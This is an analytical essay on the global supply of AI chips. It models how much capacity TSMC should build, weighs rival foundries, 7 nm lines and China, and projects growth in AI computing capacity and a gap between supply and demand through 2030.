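TSMC should build enough capacity that demand has a probability *p* of not exceeding it. If being one wafer short costs as much as having capacity for one wafer sit idle, *p* is 50 percent and TSMC should build for the median forecast.

Suppose that AI demand for wafers in 2029 is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 6 times its 2026 level. A wafer sells for $20,000 and costs $2,000 in materials and power, plus $6,000 in fixed costs that TSMC pays whether or not it makes the wafer. TSMC therefore earns $12,000 on each wafer it sells and loses $6,000 on each wafer's worth of capacity it leaves unused. These numbers are illustrative, though the 60 percent margin is realistic.

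| Whose losses count | Lost profit per missing wafer | Loss per idle wafer | *p* | Best capacity (multiple of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, simplest case | $12,000 | $6,000 | 67% | 4.7 |
| TSMC without strong rivals | $6,000 | $12,000 | 33% | 3.3 |
| TSMC with strong rivals | $24,000 | $12,000 | 67% | 4.7 |
| An AI company | $91,000 | $12,000 | 88% | 5.5 |

In the simplest case, TSMC's high margin is a reason to build for more than the median forecast. The second row is closer to TSMC's actual position. Customers who can't get a wafer have no other supplier, so half of the missed orders come back later and TSMC loses only half of the profit. Idle capacity takes two years to fill. In this case, TSMC builds for 3.3 times the 2026 level, and demand exceeds supply two-thirds of the time. A shortage is therefore likely even if TSMC forecasts demand correctly.

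The AI company's figure of $91,000 per wafer comes from Patel's estimate that Anthropic would need $40 billion of computing, or 4 gigawatts, to bring in $60 billion of revenue. That leaves $5 billion a year per gigawatt, before research and salaries, to divide among the 55,000 N3 wafers that a gigawatt takes. An AI company that loses this much for each wafer it lacks would want TSMC to build 5.5 times the 2026 capacity, even if the AI company had to pay for any capacity that sat idle.

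This figure is the most doubtful in the table. If AI companies earned only a tenth as much per wafer, they would want 3.7 times the 2026 capacity, which is not much more than TSMC wants. TSMC and its customers want very different amounts of capacity only if AI is very profitable.

### Does TSMC need competition?

Ben Thompson made a similar argument, without the mathematics, in *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026). He calls TSMC a brake on the AI build-out and blames the shortage on its low spending in 2023 and 2024. He thinks TSMC was acting rationally, because excess capacity could turn its profits into losses and weaken its prices for years. But when TSMC declines to build, the risk shifts to the cloud companies, which could miss out on revenue for lack of chips. Thompson thinks this lost revenue could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

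Thompson concludes that asking TSMC to build more is useless because it has already refused to take that risk. Only the fear of losing customers to a competitor would change its decision, and the competitor's fabs would also add to supply. But moving a chip to Samsung or Intel takes years and might fail, so each customer prefers to stay with TSMC.

In the table, competition has the effect he describes. If a disappointed customer takes both this year's order and next year's to a rival, each wafer TSMC can't supply costs it $24,000 instead of $6,000, and the best capacity rises from 3.3 to 4.7.

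His account of 2023 is less convincing. TSMC had a lot of idle capacity that year, and in 2024 and 2025 packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips more than wafers did. Higher spending on fabs in 2023 would have done little to increase that supply in those two years, though it would have helped in 2026.

Since January, TSMC has raised its 2026 budget by 15 percent, added another N3 fab and more than doubled its board approvals. It did this before any rival was making leading AI accelerators in large numbers, which counts against the claim that only competition can change its behavior. Higher expected demand is enough to raise investment. In the example, shifting the demand range from 2–6 to 3–7 raises TSMC's best capacity from 3.3 to 4.3 with no new competitor. Morningstar attributes the July increase to cloud companies raising their budgets for 2027.

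Still, competition may have influenced TSMC's expansion. In July, an analyst asked Wei whether pressure from rivals affected it, and he answered that TSMC always considers the competition. In October, he said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. 金融界 reports that Deutsche Bank took this remark as a sign of further large increases in 2027 and 2028. Wei had less reason to make such a remark when Samsung and Intel were struggling to attract AI customers and Elon Musk wasn't planning a chip factory.

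TSMC's investment as a share of revenue gives Thompson more support. That share rose only from 33 percent in 2025 to about 35 percent in 2026. Goldman expects revenue to grow by 37 percent in 2027, which would leave the share at about 35 percent even if spending reaches $85 billion. TSMC is investing more because it has grown and expects more demand, but there is little sign that it is willing to take bigger risks relative to its size than before.

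Morningstar also suspects that TSMC is vague about the timing of its Arizona fabs to stay flexible. TSMC can buy land and put up a building, then see how demand develops before ordering all the machines. This is a cheap way to prepare for high demand, but it helps only if equipment makers can deliver quickly, which they can't do in 2026.

### What customers and governments could change

Customers can make TSMC build more by sharing its losses or increasing its profits. The table starts from the case without strong rivals.

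| Change | Lost profit per missing wafer | Loss per idle wafer | Best capacity (multiple of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | $12,000 | 3.3 |
| Customers cover half of the idle cost | $6,000 | $6,000 | 4.0 |
| Wafer prices rise 50% | $11,000 | $12,000 | 3.9 |
| A subsidy pays a third of fixed costs | $7,000 | $8,000 | 3.9 |

**Prepayment** is the most direct remedy, because TSMC keeps the money if the customer cancels. It would also be cheap for AI companies. Covering the full $12,000 loss on each idle wafer would cost $660 million per gigawatt, or 1.3 percent of a gigawatt's $50 billion cost. Patel expects TSMC to ask for prepayment. ASML's loans to Zeiss are a similar arrangement.

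TSMC is now being less cautious with some of its money. In July, Wei said that TSMC didn't invest in its customers' customers. But in November its board approved buying up to $500 million of shares in each of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 三立新聞網's *快訊／台積拍板了 每股配息到9元*. The amounts are tiny compared with the cost of its fabs, but if AI demand collapsed, the shares would lose value at the same time as the fabs lost orders.

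**Long-term contracts** give TSMC less protection, since their value depends on whether customers can still pay in a slump. Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research, told Wei in July that the five largest customers seemed to account for more of TSMC's business than ever. Several of them sell to the same few cloud companies and AI developers, so those customers could all ask to reduce their orders at once. TSMC would then have to choose between enforcing the contracts and keeping its customers' goodwill. Nvidia's non-cancellable orders did help it get more wafers, so TSMC gives such promises some weight.

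**Higher wafer prices** would make each missed sale more costly for TSMC. Wei rejects suddenly raising prices four- or fivefold because, he says, customers "cannot survive" it. That is probably true of phone makers. An N3 wafer yields about 550 phone chips, so quadrupling the price would raise the cost of each chip from about $36 to $145. For a gigawatt of AI chips, the same increase would add $3.3 billion, or less than 7 percent of the total cost, and AI companies could pay that.

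TSMC has reasons to charge less than it could. Huang says that price increases in the last few years only covered the rising cost of machines, materials and labor, and TSMC describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". Very high prices would give customers a stronger reason to help Samsung or Intel catch up. TSMC also has so much cash that it doesn't need the extra money. Raising prices would help only if it made TSMC want to build more, and TSMC could instead keep its plans unchanged and pay larger dividends.

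**Subsidies** lower the cost of both used and idle capacity, but governments usually tie them to a location. The United States raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. Much of the credit only offsets the higher cost of American fabs, which are much more expensive to run than Taiwanese ones. TSMC may also build in Arizona instead of Taiwan without building more in total. A subsidy for capacity that stays idle in a slump would do more to increase supply, though voters might object to paying a very profitable company for idle fabs.

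None of these remedies would help quickly. A prepayment agreed in early 2027 would mostly pay for fabs that open in 2029 or 2030, and TSMC would still have to get EUV machines for them.

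## Samsung, Intel, Terafab and older processes

Only Samsung and Intel come close to TSMC's newest nodes, and both are much smaller as foundries. TSMC's revenue is about eleven times that of Samsung's foundry unit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. Intel's foundry unit took in $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that $6.3 billion of Intel's sales that quarter were between its own divisions. If nearly all of that was foundry work, outside customers paid about $0.4 billion, less than 1 percent of TSMC's revenue.

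### Samsung

Samsung began mass-producing 2 nm chips in 2025. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware put the yield near 55 percent, too low for Samsung to make money on the node. If that figure is for a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, the yield formula used earlier implies that less than 1 percent of AI dies of 8 square centimetres would work. By the same formula, only 27 percent of the large dies would work even if the phone chip's yield rose to 85 percent. The formula understates the yield of large dies, because defects cluster and designers can switch off broken parts. Still, Samsung could be a good supplier of phone chips years before it can make a chip like Rubin at a reasonable cost.

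Most of Samsung's new 2 nm capacity will be in Taylor, Texas. Construction there stalled in 2024 and 2025 because Samsung had yield problems and no committed customers. It began moving in equipment in April 2026 and plans trial production by the end of the year, mass production in 2027 and eventually about 50,000 wafers a month. TSMC's N2 capacity at the end of 2026 will be nearly twice that.

Tesla is the main customer. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract, running through 2033, for its AI6 chip. If Tesla spends the money evenly from 2027 and pays an assumed $20,000 a wafer, it would buy about 10,000 wafers a month, a fifth of Taylor's goal. A delayed engineering run has put AI6 about six months behind schedule and moved volume production toward late 2027.

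Taylor will also make a version of Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving systems. In July, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reported that Samsung had finished the design. By September the fab was starting production early for Tesla, according to *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026). Chips for cars don't add to data center capacity, so an order from Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, would matter more. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) says such an order is possible but depends on how Taylor's ramp goes.

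Record memory profits let Samsung support a foundry that would struggle on its own, but memory also competes with the foundry for space. At Pyeongtaek, its largest site, Samsung has revived construction of the last planned fab because of demand for AI memory. The foundry's next process, 1.4 nm, isn't due until 2029.

### Intel

Intel's newest process in production is 18A. Intel has cut the process's manufacturing costs by 40 percent, but its foundry still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter and its programs for outside customers are unfinished, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. Intel's results don't include 18A's yield or wafer capacity, so any forecast of its output is a guess.

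Intel also needs much of that capacity for itself. In July its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that demand for Intel's products was growing faster than supply (Kovar, 2026, *Intel CEO*). By October his immediate priority was to make more Xeons, Intel's server CPUs. Weak PC sales, which Intel expects to last until at least mid-2027, may free some wafers, but Intel will probably use them for Xeons first.

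These Xeons help with the AI shortage because a Xeon can replace a CPU that AMD or Amazon would have ordered from TSMC. Through 2028, the Xeons and Intel's EMIB packaging will probably help more than any accelerators Intel makes for other companies.

The bigger test of Intel's foundry is 14A, the process after 18A. In October Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, which is complete enough for customers to do serious design work. Blackwood notes that Intel didn't name a new outside customer for large volumes of 14A in its results. Money is less of a problem than it was, since Intel has just raised $23 billion by selling shares, but new buildings will take longer. In early 2025 Intel postponed the opening of its first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031, and even with the new money it would be hard to open it much sooner.

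### Why a design can't simply move

A chip designer can't send Samsung or Intel the files it made for TSMC. Each foundry has its own rules for how close together wires can be and which transistor shapes are allowed, and its transistors behave differently electrically. These differences exist even between processes that are both called "2 nm".

Engineers can keep the chip's logical design, but they have to lay out the transistors and wires again. They also need new versions of ready-made blocks such as on-chip memory and the circuits that send data to HBM and other chips. An AI accelerator relies heavily on these fast connections, which are among the hardest parts to move. The designer therefore makes test chips first, which takes several months, then measures them and corrects the design. Once the full chip's final design goes to the foundry, it needs more months of fabrication, usually some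 fixes, and tests in real servers before production ramps up.

On the July call, Wei said that the whole process, from understanding the technology to ramping it up, takes "about five years". Quoting a customer, he said that choosing a foundry is not like buying milk from 7-Eleven, according to TSMC's transcript. Wei has an obvious interest in making the process sound difficult. Tesla's AI6 is expected to take about two and a half years from contract to volume production, including the delay. But Tesla had worked with Samsung before, the two must have started talking before they signed, and the chip still has to reach volume production.

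A company that commits to Samsung or Intel in early 2027 can therefore expect large volumes between mid-2029 and early 2032. Only customers that have already started could get large volumes in 2028.

### Terafab

Elon Musk wants to avoid the foundries altogether, and his companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build their own chip factory, Terafab, in Grimes County, Texas, near Houston. Terafab will make chips for Tesla's robots and driverless cars and for data centers in space, and Musk says it will be the largest building on Earth, according to Stimson (2026) in *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant*. The first phase will cost $16.8 billion, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). SpaceX was filing permits in early December as the construction period began (Graves, 2026, *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes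 County as construction permits advance*).

Musk's goals are far larger than the first phase. Patel says Musk wants to make a million wafers a month, which no company does on any single node, and to reach his target of 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026), a weaker source than the others, gives a cost of $119 billion for the full plan, with test chips in 2027 and a 2028 timeline.

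Samsung's campus in Taylor gives a rough idea of how much capacity this money buys. It will cost about $44 billion for 50,000 wafers a month, or $0.88 billion per thousand wafers of monthly capacity.

| Terafab plan | Cost | Wafers per month at Taylor's cost |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | $16.8 billion | 19,000 |
| Full plan | $119 billion | 135,000 |
| Musk's goal | $880 billion | 1,000,000 |

If the second fab eventually doubles Taylor's output, the costs per wafer in the table should be halved, but a million wafers a month would still cost $440 billion. The supply of machines is a harder limit. At 25 EUV exposures per wafer, a million wafers a month would take about 370 of ASML's newer machines, and ASML plans to ship about 260 machines to all its customers from 2026 to 2028.

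Terafab's schedule isn't credible for volume production. A fab usually takes two to three years to build, so this one would open between late 2028 and late 2029, and ASML has few EUV machines left to sell before 2028. Any test chips in 2027 would have to come from a small line somewhere else. Terafab also needs a manufacturing process, and Wei estimates that developing and ramping up a new one takes five to seven years.

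Using someone else's process would save years. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* that TSMC confirmed in October, for the first time, that it was in talks with Terafab. According to 张's record of the call, Wei said the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use the plant's capacity, and he was open to different kinds of cooperation as long as TSMC ran the fab.

Musk may accept the condition. In November, *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026) relayed a DIGITIMES report that Musk might let TSMC build and operate the plant. The article also mentions TSMC's fab in Dresden, which TSMC runs and mostly owns, with three customers holding the rest.

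Such a deal would put Musk's money at risk instead of TSMC's, much like a prepayment, and the output would be TSMC's rather than a rival's. The deal wouldn't add EUV machines or engineers who know how to start a fab, so some of Terafab's output would come at the expense of TSMC's other sites.

### AI chips on 7 nm lines

TSMC already has a lot of N7 capacity, and AI accelerators hardly use it. In an interview, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel why AI companies couldn't go back to N7 if EUV machines ran short.

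Dwarkesh's case starts with Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020 and made on TSMC's N7 process. The A100 reaches 312 teraflops (trillion operations per second) with 16-bit numbers, and he puts a Blackwell chip at a little over 1,000, only about three times as much. Much of Blackwell's larger advertised gain comes from using numbers with fewer bits, and some of the threefold gain comes from better design. Engineers could use both on a new 7 nm chip. He guessed that 7 nm wafers could supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts, even if each wafer did half as much as a newer one.

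His gigawatt estimate is too high. TSMC's N7 revenue in the third quarter implies about 134,000 wafers a month, close to the 150,000 he assumed. If two N7 wafers replace one N3 wafer, all of TSMC's N7 output would match only about 15 gigawatts of Rubins. Two is probably too few. The A100 has 54 billion transistors on one large die, and Rubin has 168 billion on each of its two, so it would take about three N7 wafers to match the transistors on one N3 wafer. That lowers the total to 9 gigawatts, and reaching it would require every current N7 customer to give up its wafers.

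Dylan Patel argues that a 16-bit comparison makes Rubin look worse than it is, because Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit numbers and Rubin mainly for 4- and 6-bit ones. His main objection to the comparison is about moving data. A large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange results. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used 160 GPUs to serve one model.

| Where the data moves | Approximate speed |
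|---|---|
| Within a chip | Tens to hundreds of terabytes a second |
| Between chips in a rack | About 1 terabyte a second |
| Between racks | About 0.1 terabytes a second |

A 7 nm die can handle less of a model's computation, so engineers have to split the model across more dies. More data then has to travel over slower connections, and the chips spend more time waiting for it. According to Dylan, Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as Hopper (the H100's generation) when serving DeepSeek's model at 100 tokens a second, although it does arithmetic only two or three times as fast.

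This example shows that arithmetic is a poor measure of performance, but it doesn't show that old nodes are bad. Hopper and Blackwell both use the N5 family, as Dylan points out, so the 20-fold gain came from networking and design. That supports Dwarkesh's argument, because engineers could bring some of those improvements to 7 nm. Dylan agrees, but says that other improvements in Rubin would be impossible on N7.

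Packaging several 7 nm dies together would keep more data on fast connections. Huawei does this with two dies in its newest accelerators. But Nvidia can do the same with N3 dies, so this doesn't close the gap between the two processes. Tesla went further with Dojo, putting 25 chips on a wafer-sized package that had no room for HBM. Dylan says Dojo was excellent for older image-recognition networks but poorly suited to the transformers behind current AI models.

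A new 7 nm accelerator would be much better than an A100, as Dwarkesh says, but it would be further behind Rubin than a transistor count suggests, as Dylan says. The stronger reason not to build one in 2027 is that, if HBM is the main limit, pairing it with a slower processor would waste scarce memory.

Dwarkesh responded that AI agents that work for hours could use ordinary memory, which is slower but needs fewer wafers. Dylan replied that customers don't want slow models. He thinks Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus model by a factor of four or five by running it at half the speed. Anthropic doesn't offer this, which he takes as a sign that few would buy it. Customers may accept slower models if computing gets much scarcer. Dylan concedes that companies might become desperate enough to use 7 nm, despite the higher cost and power use.

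### China

China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes Huawei's AI chips on a 7 nm process. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026. Each does about a fifth as much 16-bit arithmetic as a Rubin, so together they would match about a third of a gigawatt of Rubins, less than 2 percent of the AI capacity the world is adding. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to split its finest patterns between several DUV exposures. Export controls also keep the best HBM out of China. Dylan Patel says all of China's 7 nm capacity uses ASML's DUV machines. He expects that by 2030 China will make perhaps 100 DUV machines a year and have a small number of working EUV machines. He thinks China could catch up by 2035, which is too late for the shortage. Nearly all of the AI chips made in China stay there, so they help other buyers only if Chinese companies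 order less from TSMC.

### How much this adds to TSMC's output

The table shows how many N3 wafers would provide the same AI computing as each source. It covers only data center chips.

| N3-equivalent wafers per month | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 3,000–15,000 | 10,000–50,000 |
| Intel | 0–5,000 | 0–30,000 |
| Terafab without TSMC | 0 | 0–10,000 |
| 7 nm lines outside China | 0–3,000 | 0–10,000 |
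| China | 3,000–8,000 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Total | 6,000–31,000 | 15,000–130,000 |
| TSMC's wafers for AI | 280,000 | 440,000 |
| Total as a share of TSMC | 2–11% | 3–30% |

These ranges are judgments more than calculations. Samsung's high figure for 2028 assumes that its Taylor fab is full, that 60 percent of the fab's wafers go to data center AI, and that each wafer produces half as much as a TSMC wafer. Its high figure for 2030 assumes yields close to TSMC's and more capacity than Samsung has announced. Intel's high figure depends on customers it hasn't named. China's high figures assume that output doubles every year. TSMC's figure for 2030 assumes growth of 25 percent a year after 2028.

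The high estimates are unlikely to all come true, partly because Samsung, Intel and Terafab would compete for the same machines and customers. A reasonable central guess is that the alternatives' combined output will equal 5 percent of TSMC's AI output in 2028 and 11 percent in 2030. The 2030 figure is about 50,000 wafers a month, or 11 gigawatts a year, compared with a middle estimate of 100 gigawatts for demand.

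Rivals could help more by making other chips that TSMC makes now. Moving phone chips to Samsung would free TSMC wafers for AI, and Samsung's yield problems matter much less for such small dies. If phone makers and CPU designers moved 20,000 wafers a month away from TSMC by 2028, AI companies would gain more wafers than the central guess for all the direct sources combined. But those designs also take years to move, and phone makers have been slow to leave TSMC even as AI companies outbid them.

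## What chip supply implies for the growth of AI computing

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). By the earlier estimates, the number of wafers TSMC makes for AI will grow about 1.7-fold in 2027 and 1.3-fold in 2028. To keep up the 2.5-fold pace in 2028, chip designers would have to nearly double the computing power they get from each wafer that year, a much larger gain than they usually achieve in a year.

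### Growth so far

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures chips in H100-equivalents, based on peak 8-bit arithmetic, so a TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100s. Nvidia lists 17.5 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic for Rubin and about 2 for the H100, so a Rubin counts as nearly nine H100s. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That puts sales during 2025 at about 13 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, to about 33 million, the total will reach about 53 million.

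In 2023, sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia hadn't recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. The wafer figures point to a lull. By the earlier estimate, the number of wafers for AI roughly quadrupled in 2026, while the computing capacity sold grew much less. CPUs and network chips explain part of the difference, but many of the wafers were probably for Rubins that Nvidia hadn't yet sold.

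Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. Their total computing power rose faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because a larger share of them were newer models.

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. AI developers outpaced the chip supply partly by training for longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the scaling since 2018. Runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Growth would then slow from fivefold to about 2.9-fold a year, unless developers compensated by using more chips at once.

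### What earlier forecasts assumed about TSMC

In its August 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 to 400 million) for a single training run in 2030, enough for 9×10²⁹ operations. Its overall forecast was only 2×10²⁹ operations, which would need about 20 million H100-equivalents, because it expected power supply to limit training runs more than chip supply would.

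Epoch AI estimated how many chips one training run could use from factory output by assuming that the leading developer would own 10 to 40 percent of the world's AI chips and use about 80 percent of them for training. If the leading developer owns 25 percent, a training run on 100 million chips would require 500 million chips worldwide.

The study treated packaging and memory as the limits, which was right for 2024 and 2025, but it underestimated how fast the industry would expand. TSMC was then planning to increase packaging capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026. Starting from the roughly 34,000 CoWoS wafers a month that Epoch AI expected at the end of 2024, capacity would have reached about 87,000 by the end of 2026. Forecasts for that date are now at least 115,000. Epoch AI also expected all AI data centers in the United States to draw about 30 gigawatts in 2030, but Patel estimates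 that the country is adding 20 gigawatts in 2026 alone.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated AI's demand for chips from investment trends. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he extrapolated AI spending to about $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He calculated that this would require chips equivalent to about a quarter of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output in 2026, all of it in 2028 and four times that output in 2030. He thought TSMC would have to build dozens of large new fabs to meet this demand.

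The compute forecast accompanying *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. This combined 1.35-fold annual growth in chip performance with 1.65-fold growth in chip production. The production figure depended on AI using only a small share of TSMC's leading-edge wafers, so that output could grow as fast as packaging and memory allowed.

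| Forecast | Expected | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading-edge wafers grow 5–20% a year | About 50% a year since 2024 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | AI gets about 20% of them by 2030 | About 30% already |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI uses 25% of 2024's leading-edge output in 2026 | About 70% |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 41 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 | About 53 million |

The estimates in the last column count wafers on N5 and newer nodes, and the 41 million figure assumes steady growth between the two dates in the *AI 2027* forecast. All the forecasts were too low for 2026. But AI companies beat them partly by taking over wafers that already existed, so they won't necessarily beat the forecasts for 2030.

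### The argument for a slowdown

In *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argued that training compute can't keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. He estimated that it was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because of rising budgets, and projected that the largest training systems would cost about $140 billion each in 2028. If budgets then stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. At the current pace, training compute grows about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower pace would take until about 2050.

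A reply to the post, using the same growth rates as the *AI 2027* forecast, replaced money with silicon:

**growth in training compute = chip performance × chip production × share of chips in one run**

For the next three years, that gave 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's figure. The factor of 1.5 drops out once one developer can't increase its share any further, and production grows more slowly once AI chips have used up the spare wafers and further growth depends on new fabs. For the longer term, the commenter expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and performance 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold a year combined.

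Profit margins explain part of the difference between 1.4 and 1.56. If budgets stop growing, chip designers may have to cut prices, so the same money would buy more chips. Nesov answered that margins could be cut this way only once. He estimated that they make up at most about 60 percent of a training system's cost, and that eliminating them would shorten the roughly 22 years by less than three. He also allowed for budgets growing slowly, by about 1.1-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 1.54, so the two methods nearly agree.

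Another commenter questioned whether chips would keep improving. If chip sales stopped growing, chip companies would have less money for research just as improvements became harder. This is a reasonable worry about the 2030s, but it matters less before then because designers have already begun work on most of the chips that will be sold by 2030.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 by looking at how much computing AI developers use. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the industry, but they can't keep doing so once they use most of the world's chips. After that, they could grow fourfold a year only if investment in AI data centers, already approaching $1 trillion a year, more than doubled every year.

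### Three supply scenarios

The scenarios below use the four factors introduced at the start. "Wafers" means all N3 and newer wafers, plus the few N5 wafers that still go to AI.

| | 2026 | 2028 low | 2028 central | 2028 high | 2030 low | 2030 central | 2030 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, millions | 2.95 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.25 |
| AI share | 53% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 72% | 75% | 80% |
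| Wafers for AI, millions | 1.55 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Accelerators per AI wafer (2026 = 1) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Performance per accelerator (2026 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| **New computing capacity (2026 = 1)** | 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 12 | 21 |
| H100-equivalents sold, millions | 33 | 80 | 130 | 180 | 170 | 380 | 690 |

The central scenario uses the earlier estimates of TSMC's N3 and N2 output in 2028, then assumes that AI's wafers grow by 25 percent a year. In the low scenario, some fabs open late and phone makers keep more of the N2 output. In the high scenario, TSMC gets more EUV machines than seems likely. AI would then need about 70 percent of the world's EUV time in 2030, compared with 57 percent in the central scenario and the 50 percent assumed for the 84-gigawatt ceiling.

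The number of accelerators per wafer falls by 15 percent a year in all three scenarios, because designers keep putting more silicon in each package, as Nvidia is doing with Rubin Ultra.

Performance per accelerator grows 1.6-fold a year in the central scenario, the average since 2015 in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The low scenario uses 1.4 because part of that average came from using numbers with fewer bits, and there is little room left to shorten them. The high scenario uses 1.75. A single generation can do much better than the average; Rubin has 3.5 times Blackwell's 8-bit performance.

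Multiplying the last two factors gives growth in computing per wafer of 1.36-fold a year in the central scenario, almost the same as the 1.35 in *AI 2027*. The calculation leaves out Samsung, Intel and the other alternatives to TSMC. The earlier central guess is that they would add about 5 percent in 2028 and 11 percent in 2030.

H100-equivalents also leave out memory, because they measure only arithmetic performance. If memory makers could supply only 2.5 times as much HBM in 2028 as in 2026, instead of the 3.3 times estimated earlier, designers could put a quarter less memory in each accelerator and sell just as many, without changing the number of H100-equivalents.

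The measure can also understate progress. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### What happens when AI's share stops rising

The central scenario, split into annual steps, shows where the growth comes from.

| Growth over the previous year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
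| AI share | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Computing per AI wafer | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| **New computing capacity** | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Growth in 2027 is close to the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year because AI companies are still taking wafers from phone makers and it is N2's first full year at high volume. Both effects are mostly over by 2028. If AI's share of wafers then stayed fixed, growth would be about 1.2 × 1.36, or 1.6-fold a year. Annual sales of computing capacity would take about 17 months to double, compared with 9 months now.

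The slowdown therefore starts a year or two before the one Nesov predicted. He expected AI companies to run out of money, while in this scenario they still want more chips than TSMC can make. If they also ran out of money, TSMC would have little reason to add wafers, and growth would fall to the 1.36-fold that comes from better chips.

Growth in the total number of chips in use slows more gradually. The total grows 2.4-fold in 2027, 2-fold in 2028, 1.9-fold in 2029 and 1.8-fold in 2030, when it reaches about 870 million H100-equivalents. In the low scenario, which makes pessimistic assumptions about TSMC, it reaches about 480 million, close to the 500 million implied by the estimate Epoch AI considered most likely in 2024.

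### Comparison with demand

At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the 1.55 million AI wafers in 2026 would supply about 28 gigawatts. The earlier demand table used an output of 20 gigawatts, which is Patel's figure for the United States alone. The table below starts from 28 gigawatts instead, with the same 2026 shortages and 2030 demand.

| Gigawatts of AI chips per year | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
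| Supply, low | 28 | 50 | 73 |
| Supply, central | 28 | 61 | 95 |
| Supply, high | 28 | 71 | 120 |
| Demand, low | 36 | 44 | 52 |
| Demand, middle | 42 | 65 | 100 |
| Demand, high | 56 | 108 | 208 |

In the central supply scenario, supply is within about 6 percent of middle-scenario demand in both 2028 and 2030. If demand is low, the shortage ends by 2028 even in the low supply scenario. If demand is high, supply meets only two-thirds of it in 2028 and less than three-fifths in 2030, even in the high supply scenario.

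A fixed 55,000 wafers per gigawatt is a fair assumption for later years. Epoch AI finds that leading chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year. In the central scenario, computing per wafer grows almost as fast, so the number of wafers per gigawatt hardly changes.

The demand figures are less reliable, and the near-term ones are probably too low. They assume steady growth to 2030, which is only 24 percent a year in the middle case. The supply of wafers for AI grows 1.7-fold in 2027, so the shortage would shrink that year even in the high-demand case. But TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. If the company is right, demand must grow at least 1.7-fold in 2027, faster than in any of the three cases.

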